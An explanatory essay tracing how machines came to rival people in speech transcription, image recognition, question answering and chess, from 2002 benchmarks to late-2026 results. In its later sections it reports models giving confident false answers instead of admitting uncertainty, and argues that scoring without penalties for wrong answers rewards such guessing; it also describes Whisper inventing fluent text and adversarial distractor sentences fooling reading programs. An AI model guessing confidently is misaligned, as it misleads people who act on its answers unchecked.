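Much of the gap between the two human figures came from words the transcribers left out. In the calls between friends and relatives, Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times, and IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. People working quickly tend to skip small words that add little to the meaning. IBM's transcribers could also listen to the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard it in separate fragments, as the machine did.

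Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, called human performance a moving target. Although both worked at Microsoft, they agreed that IBM had tried much more thoroughly to find the limits of human accuracy. They pointed out that even more transcribers could take part and discuss their disagreements, so it is unclear where to stop. An earlier study of other telephone calls found that transcribers disagreed on 4.1 to 4.5 per cent of words when they worked very carefully and 9.6 per cent when they worked quickly. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) adds that 95 per cent of the disagreements between the careful transcribers were judgement calls, for instance over contractions or very rapid speech. At error rates below about 4 per cent, then, the correct transcription is often uncertain.

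IBM's other objection was that the machine had been trained on most of the voices in the test. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard half, 36 also appeared in the training recordings. Stolcke and Droppo therefore looked at the remaining four. The machine did worse on them, with an average error rate of 7.5 per cent instead of 5.9, but the human transcribers did worse by almost the same amount, 7.7 per cent instead of 6.0. The transcribers had not trained on any of these voices, so the four speakers were probably harder to understand. This is weak evidence because there were only four speakers, but it is better evidence than the overlap alone.

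Humans and machines also made similar mistakes, mostly with short words such as "and" and "it". The main exception was that the machine often confused "uh", which signals that the speaker has not finished, with "uh-huh", which encourages the other speaker to continue. Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors at a speech conference a correct transcript beside one by a human and one by a machine, and asked them to tell the human's from the machine's. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53 per cent, which is not significantly better than guessing.

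Microsoft's system reached an error rate of 5.1 per cent in August 2017, equal to the human rate IBM had measured on conversations between strangers. By 2021 IBM's system had beaten that rate and equalled the human rate on conversations between friends and relatives. Tüske and colleagues were cautious about this result, partly because they had tuned some of the system's settings on the same test. Their system still made slightly more errors than the human transcribers on the recordings from April 2002 (6.3 per cent against 6.0) and on a set from 2004 (5.2 against 4.7).

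The official transcripts also contained errors. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to correct the reference transcripts for the calls between strangers. Most of the corrections concerned contractions, because the official software had turned every "I'm" into "I am". These corrections, together with fairer scoring rules, halved the measured error rate of IBM's 2021 system from 4.6 to 2.3 per cent. Two human transcription services had error rates of 4.3 and 4.8 per cent under the new rules.

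This makes the case for the machine much stronger, though the conditions were not quite equal. IBM's system received the exact start and end of each utterance, while the human services worked from complete recordings. Commercial speech recognisers that also worked from complete recordings had error rates of 4.5 to 9.7 per cent. They cost between 3 and 7 cents a minute, compared with $1.25 and $2.75 for the two human services.

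### Computer vision in 2002

In 2002, computer vision had no single measure comparable to word error rate, because researchers worked on many separate tasks. They had made the most progress with faces.

Paul Viola and Michael Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, described a program that could find faces in 15 small video images a second on an ordinary computer. It moved a window across the image and compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it. The eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks below them. Adding up every pixel in every rectangle would have been slow, so the program first made a table that gave, for each point, the total brightness of everything above and to the left. It could then find the total for any rectangle from the four values at its corners:

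bottom right − top right − bottom left + top left.

Viola and Jones designed this family of comparisons, but a learning procedure selected about 6,000 useful ones from well over 100,000 candidates. The program, which was designed to detect faces seen from the front, applied them in stages and rejected a window as soon as it failed a stage, so it spent very little time on sky or walls. On a standard set of 130 photographs containing 507 faces, it found about 91 per cent of the faces and made 50 false detections.

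Recognising whose face it was remained harder. The US government's Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 compared commercial programs, using 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people in its largest trial. When set to let through 1 per cent of impostors, the best programs confirmed about 90 per cent of genuine identities in normal indoor light, but only about 50 per cent outdoors. The best program's first choice was right 85 per cent of the time when searching 800 people, but only 73 per cent when searching all 37,437.

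Programs could do very little with objects in general. In *Object Class Recognition by Unsupervised Scale-Invariant Learning*, Fergus, Perona and Zisserman (2003) built separate models for a handful of categories, including motorbikes, aeroplanes and spotted cats. Each model was used to detect whether its object was in a picture, and was right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A year later, some of the same researchers tried 101 categories at once, and their program chose the right one less than a fifth of the time. This fits Feigenbaum's view that vision programs worked well only when somebody specified the objects beforehand.

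### From hand-designed features to ImageNet

For most of the next decade, vision programs first converted an image into features that people had designed, then used a general learning procedure to assign it a category. One of the most popular features, David Lowe's SIFT, described a small patch of an image by the directions of its edges. It divided the patch into 16 cells and measured the strength of the edges in eight directions in each cell, giving 128 numbers. A program could count how often different kinds of patch appeared and learn which counts were typical of a bicycle or a dog, but it could not learn to measure anything the designers of its features had left out.

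A convolutional network learns the features as well. It moves a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each number by the brightness of the pixel underneath and adds up the results. For example, a filter might have three rows, each containing −1, 0 and 1. Over an area of uniform brightness, the positive and negative numbers cancel, and the result is 0. If the left and middle columns of pixels are black (0) and the right column is white (1), the result is 3, so this filter detects vertical edges. The network starts with random filters, and training adjusts them. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones and can respond to corners, textures and eventually whole objects.

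As with speech, the method existed long before it succeeded. Around 1990, Yann LeCun and colleagues built convolutional networks that read handwritten digits, and banks later used them to read cheques. Photographs of ordinary objects vary far more than digits, and there were too few labelled examples to train a large network.

Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built ImageNet by collecting millions of photographs from the internet and paying people online to check what each one showed. The annual ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Its main score was top-5 error, the share of new photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matched the official label. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5 per cent.

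| Year | Winning method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Convolutional network, 8 layers | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Convolutional networks, 22 layers | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Convolutional networks, up to 152 layers | 3.6% |

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network had about 60 million weights, and they trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The runner-up still used hand-designed features and had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Almost everyone in the competition switched to convolutional networks within two years.

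Very deep networks had been difficult to train because adding layers could make the results worse. The 2015 winner, from Microsoft, solved this with shortcuts that let information skip some layers. Microsoft's 2016 speech system and IBM's 2017 system also used these residual networks to recognise sounds, treating the changing frequencies of speech much like an image.

### Did machines match people on ImageNet?

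The human figure for ImageNet came mainly from one person. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that one annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set with a top-5 error of 5.1 per cent. A second annotator practised on 100 photographs, then labelled 258 from the test set with an error of 12.0 per cent.

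In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, reported an error of 4.94 per cent and described it as the first result to surpass human-level performance. The margin was far too small to support this, because the annotator's score was based on 1,500 photographs and is uncertain by about 1.1 percentage points either way. Later that year the competition winner had an error of 3.6 per cent, which was clearly lower than the annotator's.

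The test also required unusual knowledge. Its 1,000 categories included about 120 breeds of dog, and confusing two kinds of terrier counted as much against a person as mistaking a dog for a chair. The human annotators sometimes forgot that a category existed. Kaiming He and colleagues acknowledged these problems and wrote that their result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

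Later researchers measured people more carefully, as IBM had done for speech. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people over many months and accepted every correct label when a photograph showed several things. Only the newest models, from 2020, equalled the best of the five. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the people were still 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model. The gap grew to 10 points on a new set of photographs other researchers had collected by nearly the same procedure. Every model did worse on the new set, while people did equally well on both. The models had evidently learned some things that were true only of the original collection.

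### Models that handle images and text together

A network trained for ImageNet could choose only among its 1,000 categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI removed this limit with a model called CLIP. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, and trained two networks, one for images and one for text, to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its caption. To classify a photograph, a user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a zebra", and CLIP picks the one whose numbers are most similar to the photograph's. On ImageNet, CLIP was about as accurate as a standard residual network from 2015, without training on any of the competition's 1.2 million labelled photographs.

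CLIP could match descriptions to images but not write answers. Developers later connected image networks to large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, so that one system could describe a photograph or explain a diagram. When MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about charts, diagrams, medical scans and other images, appeared in November 2023, the best model answered 56 per cent correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 84 per cent in August 2025, within the human experts' range of 76 to 89 per cent.

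### What still goes wrong

The models of 2025 could score highly on hard questions yet fail to see simple things reliably. In September 2025 Alek Safar tested eleven of them on ClockBench, a set of questions about pictures of 180 analogue clocks. People read the time correctly in 89 per cent of cases, and the best model in 13 per cent. Models of that period also made mistakes when counting overlapping shapes and following a line through a tangle. Many examination questions give enough information in the text for a model to work out the answer without examining the picture closely, whereas reading a clock requires measuring the positions of its hands. Newer models have probably reduced this gap, since developers can train them on any known weakness.

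Speech recognition also remains uneven. Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, which led a public ranking of speech recognisers when it appeared in July 2025, had an error rate of about 1.6 per cent on clearly read audiobooks. The rate was about 10 per cent on meetings recorded through headsets and on company earnings calls, where speakers have accents from many countries. Noise as loud as the voice raised the error rate on audiobooks to about 10 per cent, and louder noise raised it to about 30 per cent.

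Speech is harder still to recognise when several people are talking in one room, because the machine has to separate overlapping voices and work out who said what. In a 2024 challenge called NOTSOFAR-1, a leading entry had an error rate of about 14 per cent with several microphones and 23 per cent with one. These rates include words credited to the wrong speaker.

An average can also hide large differences between groups of speakers. Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large companies in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) and found average error rates of 35 per cent for Black Americans and 19 per cent for white Americans. End-to-end systems have introduced another kind of error. In 2024 Koenecke and other colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper, which had been trained on 680,000 hours of recordings, invented phrases or sentences in about 1 per cent of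 its transcripts, often where the speaker had paused. The inventions were fluent, so a reader without the recording could easily believe them, whereas a recogniser of 2002 would more often have produced obvious nonsense.

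## How did machines come to answer open questions?

Neural networks changed open question answering much as they changed speech and vision, by replacing chains of separate, partly hand-built components. In 2002 the best programs could find short factual answers in a collection of news articles. IBM's Watson, a far larger system of the same general design, won a television quiz in 2011. Large language models now answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, either from memory or with a search engine. They are less good at recognising when they do not know the answer, an ability researchers were already trying to measure in 2002.

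### The question answering track of 2002

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of workshops at which NIST gives research groups the same task and compares their results. It added a question answering track in 1999. In 2002 more than thirty groups received 500 questions and about 1,033,000 articles from the New York Times and two news agencies, the Associated Press and Xinhua. Their programs had to give one answer to each question without human help and name an article that supported the answer. The correct response was "NIL" for the 46 questions that the articles did not answer.

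In 2002 the answers also had to be exact. One question in 2001 was "What river in the US is known as the Big Muddy?", and the assessors accepted not only "the Mississippi" but also jumbled fragments in which "Mississippi" appeared beside "Mark Twain" or "Minnesota". Such fragments no longer counted, because they did not show that the program had identified the answer.

Each program also had to list its 500 answers in order of confidence. Its main score was the average, over every position i in the list, of

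(correct answers among the first i) / i.

Suppose two programs each answer two out of four questions correctly. The one that lists its correct answers first scores (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 1/2) / 4, or 0.79, while the one that lists them last scores 0.21. A program that lists its answers in random order scores, on average, its share of correct answers, which here is 0.5.

A system from Language Computer Corporation, a Texas company, won easily. It answered 415 questions correctly, or 83 per cent, and scored 0.856. The second-place system answered 54.2 per cent correctly and finished ahead of one that answered 58.0 per cent correctly, because it ranked its answers better. The other seven of the ten leading groups got between about a quarter and two-fifths of their answers right. IBM's system came fifth, with about 36 per cent correct.

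The winner was much better at finding answers than at judging which were right. Its score was only slightly above the 0.83 it could have expected from putting its answers in random order. It was the best at recognising questions with no answer, but only 37 of its 64 NIL responses were right.

### Why 83 per cent did not solve the problem

*Evaluating the Evaluation*, by the track's coordinator, Ellen Voorhees, called the track's task "a very restricted version of the general question answering problem". The questions could be about anything, but they were all closed-class, meaning that each had a definite answer, usually a noun phrase. "Who invented the paper clip?" is a closed-class question, whereas "How does a paper clip hold paper together?" is not. NIST took the questions from the logs of two search engines, corrected their spelling and grammar, and left out requests for definitions,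 such as "What are polymers?". It also mostly chose questions that its assessors had been able to answer from the articles. A program therefore usually had to find one existing sentence, and never had to combine several sources into an explanation.

An answer counted as right if an article supported it, which did not guarantee that it was true. The Mississippi and the Missouri are both nicknamed the Big Muddy, for example, and many Americans would say the name means the Missouri. An expert might mention both rivers, but a program could be marked right without detecting the ambiguity.

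The scores were also meant for comparing systems, not for measuring how close any system was to a solution. Voorhees had three assessors judge every answer independently and found that they disagreed on half of the answers that were not obviously wrong. Some accepted "Kidman" as the name of Tom Cruise's wife, while others wanted "Nicole Kidman". These disagreements hardly affected the ranking of the systems, but they make an absolute figure such as 83 per cent less certain.

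The TREC results were consistent with McCarthy and Gray calling the general problem unsolved. Gray's World Memex had to answer questions and summarise text as well as an expert in the field. The TREC winner could do neither, and most of its competitors could answer fewer than half of the closed-class questions.

### One question through the pipeline

The systems differed greatly, but most classified the question, retrieved passages, extracted possible answers and checked them. The Big Muddy question shows how this worked.

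The program infers from the words "what river" that the answer must be a river. It then searches the articles for passages containing words such as "river", "US" and "Big Muddy". One passage describes the Mississippi as the longest river in the country and gives its nickname. Others mention Mark Twain's book *Life on the Mississippi*, or Mud Island in Memphis. The program collects Mississippi, Mark Twain, Minnesota and Memphis from these passages as candidates. It discards Twain because he is a person, and Minnesota and Memphis because a list of place names classes them as a state and a city. Mississippi is a state too, so a program that allows each name only one type could discard the right answer.

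The last step is to check whether the passage supports the candidate answer. Many programs measured how close the candidate was to the words of the question, or counted how often the two appeared together on the web. At BBN Technologies, an American research company, Xu, Licuanan and colleagues found that a few simple constraints on the candidates improved a purely retrieval-based method. They also found that a few simple features of the question and answer were enough to give a useful estimate of confidence.

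The winning system went further and tried to prove its answers. Moldovan, Clark and colleagues, in *COGEX*, describe how it translated both the question and the passage into logic. In simplified form, the question asks for an x such that

river(x) and in(x, US) and known_as(x, Big Muddy).

The passage supplies known_as(Mississippi, Big Muddy) and the fact that the Mississippi is the longest river in the US. The prover also needs a rule that the longest river in a country is a river in that country. It can then substitute Mississippi for x and derive all three conditions. When the prover could not complete a proof, it dropped some of the conditions and gave the answer a lower score. The prover increased the number of correct answers by about 30 per cent. Without it, the system would have answered about 64 per cent of the questions correctly, still more than any other system.

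A program could also use world knowledge to detect a misleading passage. When asked for the population of Maryland, IBM's program found a sentence that gave Maryland's population as 50,000 and growing rapidly, but the sentence was about nutria, a large rodent. IBM had connected the program to Cyc, Lenat's hand-built collection of common-sense facts, which contained a figure of about five million people for the state. The program therefore rejected the nutria figure and chose a better answer. This worked only because Cyc already contained the approximate answer.

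### How Watson worked

IBM's next challenge was *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. The host reads out a clue, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may respond. A wrong response loses as much money as a right one earns, so contestants should press only when they are fairly confident. Good champions answered about 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and were right about 85 to 95 per cent of the time. IBM's TREC program was right about 13 per cent of the time when tested on old clues. The clues used puns, hints and roundabout descriptions, and rarely asked for a simple type of answer such as a river.

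David Ferrucci led a team that spent about four years building Watson. Like the TREC systems, it analysed the question, searched a collection of text and extracted candidate answers, but it delayed choosing among them. It ran many searches with different methods and typically produced hundreds of candidates. It then searched for evidence about each one and scored that evidence with dozens of separate programs.

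IBM illustrated the need for different kinds of scorer with a clue about an explorer. In May 1898, Portugal celebrated the 400th anniversary of his arrival in India. Suppose one passage reports that a man called Gary arrived in India in May after celebrating an anniversary in Portugal, and another reports that Vasco da Gama landed at Kappad Beach in May 1498. A scorer that counts matching words will rank Gary higher, because the first passage shares more words with the clue. But another scorer can subtract 400 from 1898, a third can match "landed" with "arrival", and a fourth can look up Kappad Beach and find that it is in India.

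Watson combined the scores using weights that it had learned from thousands of old clues with known answers. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores for a candidate and w₀ to wₙ are the weights, the basic formula for its confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ.

A useful scorer gets a large weight, and one that tends to favour wrong answers can get a negative weight. The weighted scores are combined to estimate the probability that the candidate is right. Watson buzzed when its best candidate's probability passed a threshold, which depended partly on the state of the game.

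Answering one question took IBM's Watson about two hours on a single processor. The version that played Jeopardy! on television had 2,880 processor cores and needed about three seconds. It stored roughly 200 million pages of text and was not connected to the internet.

### The quiz and the business

In February 2011 Watson played a two-game Jeopardy! match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful contestants. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

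The totals overstate Watson's advantage in answering questions, because Jennings and Rutter knew many of the answers Watson gave but could not press the buzzer in time. Watson received each clue as text and pressed a real button, but with faster and more consistent timing than a person. It could not hear the other players, so it once repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given.

Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and another after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. A TREC program would probably have ruled out a Canadian city at once, but Watson gave the category little weight because categories on the show were often misleading. Its confidence in Toronto was low, about 14 per cent, and it had bet only $947.

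IBM then sold Watson to businesses and hospitals, with much less success. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a system for advising cancer doctors, according to a University of Texas audit, and shelved it before it came into regular use. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by another product, Watson for Oncology. Results were better at a hospital in India, where the product's advice agreed with a specialist panel's in 93 per cent of 638 breast cancer cases, though this did not show that it improved anyone's treatment. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business to an investment firm, after spending about $4 billion on acquisitions to build it.

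"Watson" had by then become a brand name for many products, so their failures are weak evidence about the quiz machine. But they show how much the method depended on conditions that *Jeopardy!* happened to supply. The team could learn the weights from thousands of old clues with agreed answers. According to STAT, doctors had trained Watson for Oncology on a small number of invented patients, and the best treatment for a real patient is often uncertain even afterwards.

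### Reading tests and human scores

Neural networks took over the step of finding an answer within a passage. In 2016 researchers at Stanford University released SQuAD, a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The program received each question with its paragraph, and every answer was a run of words in that paragraph. The task was therefore easier than Reddy's textbook problem and left out the search that open question answering requires.

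SQuAD had two scores. One was the percentage of answers that matched a person's answer exactly, apart from details such as punctuation. The other, F1, gave credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer is "Mississippi River" and the program returns "Mississippi", all the words it returned are correct, but it found only half of the words in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two proportions:

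2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

The researchers obtained a human score by comparing one person's answers with those of others. People matched exactly 82.3 per cent of the time and had an F1 of 91.2 per cent. Many mismatches were about where an answer began or ended, much like the dispute over "Kidman" at TREC.

In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored 82.4 and 82.7 per cent on exact match, and news reports said that machines could now read better than people. Alibaba's lead over people amounted to about 13 of the roughly 9,500 test questions, and both systems were still more than two points behind people on F1. That October, Google's BERT clearly beat people on both measures, with 87.4 per cent on exact match and 93.2 per cent on F1. Its developers had trained it to fill in missing words in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles before training it on SQuAD.

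Robin Jia and Percy Liang had already found a serious weakness in such systems in 2017. They added a sentence to each paragraph that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. For example, one question asked which quarterback had been 38 years old in a particular Super Bowl, and the answer was John Elway. When they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in an imaginary "Champ Bowl", a leading program answered Jeff Dean. The average F1 of sixteen programs fell from 75 to 36 per cent. People's scores also fell, from about 93 to 80 per cent, partly because the test counted the worst result from several versions of each paragraph. The programs had evidently relied on similar words far more than people did. (Researchers tested common sense separately, with pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas.)

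Another weakness of SQuAD was that every question had an answer in the paragraph, so a program could just pick the most likely phrase. In 2018 the Stanford group added more than 50,000 questions that looked answerable but were not. A strong program that had scored 86 per cent on the original test scored 66 per cent on the new one, while people scored about 89. The TREC systems had struggled with NIL for the same reason. By the following spring, though, new systems had passed the human score on the new test too.

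A good SQuAD score also did not mean that a program could find the right passage itself. In 2017 Danqi Chen and colleagues connected a neural reader to a search of all of Wikipedia. The system gave an exact answer to about 70 per cent of the questions when it received the right paragraph, but only about 30 per cent when it had to find the paragraph itself.

### Answering from memory

A large language model can answer a question without consulting any document. Training adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the next word, or part of a word, in enormous amounts of text. If many texts connect the Big Muddy with the Mississippi, training makes "Mississippi" a likely continuation of a sentence about the Big Muddy. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing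 the text.

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned this way, answered 71 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, without looking anything up. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for that test, but had included a few dozen examples in its instructions.

This kind of memory differs from the article collection at TREC in two ways. The weights do not keep a separate record of each fact and its source, so a model cannot look up where it learned something. The network also always assigns probabilities to the possible next words, even when its training contained nothing relevant, so it can produce a precise but false date or name for an event its training barely covered. Researchers call such plausible errors hallucinations. They are most likely with rare facts, which appear too seldom in the training text for a model to learn them reliably.

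Models can learn to say that they do not know, but many tests discourage it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p) on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is more than one half. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests that do not penalise wrong answers have reinforced overconfidence. A developer who uses such tests to choose between two versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

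### Answering with live search

Models can also search the web before answering. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the system adds text from them to the model's input. The model may then search again or write an answer with links to its sources. The steps resemble those of a TREC system, but one network now interprets the question, chooses what to search for, compares the passages and writes the answer. It can also combine information from several pages, which closed-class questions did not require.

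Web search makes language models much more accurate on short factual questions. On SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2024, the company's GPT-4o answered about 38 per cent of questions correctly without search. A version with web search, released in 2025, answered 90 per cent correctly.

The answer can still be wrong if the page is wrong or the model misreads it. In May 2024 Google's search summaries included advice to add glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. Search also doesn't remove the need for memory. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to interpret the context and any abbreviations in a question to write a good query. It also has to identify when a search is needed.

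### How often do models guess in late 2026?

The firm Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of their developers, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience to measure the models' factual knowledge and how often they guess. The original version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The firm gives the models no access to search or documents and instructs them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades the answers. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

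The "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the percentage of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. It is not the percentage of the model's answers that are false. For example, a model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59 per cent has given wrong answers to about 24 questions, which is 59 per cent of the other 40.

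In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave more correct answers than GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported a rate of 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra. Google's two newest models guessed far less, at 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

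The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This score and the other figures show how many questions out of 100 each model answered correctly and incorrectly. The numbers below are rounded, and the net scores and the accuracy of Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
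|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable 5.1, an earlier version of Anthropic's leading model, answered the most questions correctly but got about 22 in every 100 wrong. Argon answered far fewer correctly but got only about 2 in every 100 wrong. Which is more useful depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Fable may suit someone who checks every answer, but Argon is safer for someone who has to act on answers without checking them. Carbon had the highest net score, in which each wrong answer cancels out a right one, with 54. Opus followed with 48, and Fable and Argon had 46 each.

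These rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions. The test's designers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and checked their difficulty against leading models. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some ambiguous ones. The published questions may have been in the models' training data, but this does not seem to have helped much, since the models scored almost the same on the private questions.

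Progress over the previous year was still rapid. In the first results, from November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39 per cent, and only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. The best net score was 4.8, compared with 54 on the harder version a year later. Guessing has not declined steadily, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, down from 92 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, but the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in November was higher again.

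These models should be wrong less often with a search engine than they are on this test, because search can supply many of the missing facts. But when a model has high confidence in a false answer, it may give that answer instead of searching or indicating uncertainty.

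## Did general or task-specific methods do the work?

Task-specific methods won the 1997 chess match and the 2011 television quiz. General methods, above all neural networks trained on large collections of data, produced most of the later progress in speech, vision and question answering. Chess allows the best comparison because people have built strong chess programs in several quite different ways. The strongest program today combines general and task-specific methods. It judges positions with a neural network, but its search includes many refinements that programmers made for chess.

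### Three meanings of "general"

People call an AI program general for three reasons. Its designers may have built in little knowledge of the task, so the program has to learn or calculate most of what it needs. People may be able to retrain it for other tasks with little change to its method. Or a single trained program may perform many tasks.

A program can be general in one way and not in another. One that learned chess from the rules alone might be unable to do anything else. Another could play fifty games because programmers had written separate instructions for each, but those instructions would not help it play a new game.

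| System | Human knowledge of the task built in | Can people retrain the method for other tasks? | Does one trained system do many tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | A great deal: evaluation features, opening book, chess rules in the chips | Only the basic search carries over | No |
| Cambridge speech recogniser, 2002 | Some: pronunciation dictionary, choice of acoustic features | Yes, for other languages, with a new dictionary and recordings | No |
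| Watson, 2011 | A great deal: question analysis, dozens of scoring programs | Partly, with much new work | No: any subject, but only quiz clues |
| ImageNet networks, 2012–2015 | Little: convolution and a list of categories | Yes, even for speech | No |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Very little: the rules of the game | Yes, for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) | No: a separate network for each game |
| Language models, 2026 | Little about any one task, apart from examples in the training data | Yes | Yes |

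Built-in knowledge did not decline steadily over time, since Watson had more of it than the speech recogniser from nine years earlier. Only the language models are general systems.

Built-in knowledge also affects who deserves the credit. In *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, Hernández-Orallo (2016) argued that testing a program full of such knowledge amounts to testing its designers. On this view, Deep Blue's designers beat Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer. This is harder to say of AlphaZero, whose designers gave it no advice about how to play.

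### How AlphaZero learned chess

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in December 2017 as a more general version of a program it had built for Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave the full account a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. The network's weights are random at first, so both outputs start out no better than guesses.

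AlphaZero chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average value of every move along the line. In simplified form, the program follows whichever move has the highest value of

average value + p × √N / (1 + n),

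where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position and n is the number that tried this move.

Suppose a position has two moves and 100 simulations have passed through it. Move A has a probability of 0.6, and 80 simulations gave it an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.4, and 20 simulations gave it an average of 0.05. The formula gives 0.17 for A and 0.24 for B, so the next simulation tries B, even though A has the higher average so far. A move with a very low probability would get hardly any simulations, so the search can miss a good move that the network underrates. Alpha-beta pruning avoids this risk.

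To learn, AlphaZero plays both sides of a game and records the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. For each position, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here π is the share of the simulations that the search spent on a move, and the sum runs over all the moves. Reducing the first term improves the prediction of the result. Reducing the second brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's preferences. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent but the search spent 60 per cent of its simulations on it, training raises the 10 per cent. The search usually improves on the network's first guess, so the network always has a better player to copy, and a better network then improves the next search.

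Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The times were short because DeepMind used 5,000 of its special chips to generate the games. A single chip would have taken about five years to generate the games for chess.

Silver and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games. The design came from Go, where a pattern of stones works much the same way anywhere on the board. It suits chess less well, since a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the board in one move. Success in chess is therefore better evidence that the method is general than success in Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, AlphaZero was the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong.

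In its announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind called the program "a single system" that had mastered three games. The same learning method was used for all three, but the network trained on chess could not play Go. DeepMind also acknowledged that AI systems often failed at slightly modified versions of tasks they had mastered.

The rules of a game also let the program generate any number of games and determine the correct result of each one. Nobody can write down rules that generate realistic telephone conversations with their correct transcripts, so AlphaZero's method could not simply replace the recordings that speech recognisers learn from.

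### The match against Stockfish

In 2017, Stockfish was one of the strongest chess programs in the world, and it still judged positions using features that people had designed, as Deep Blue had. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

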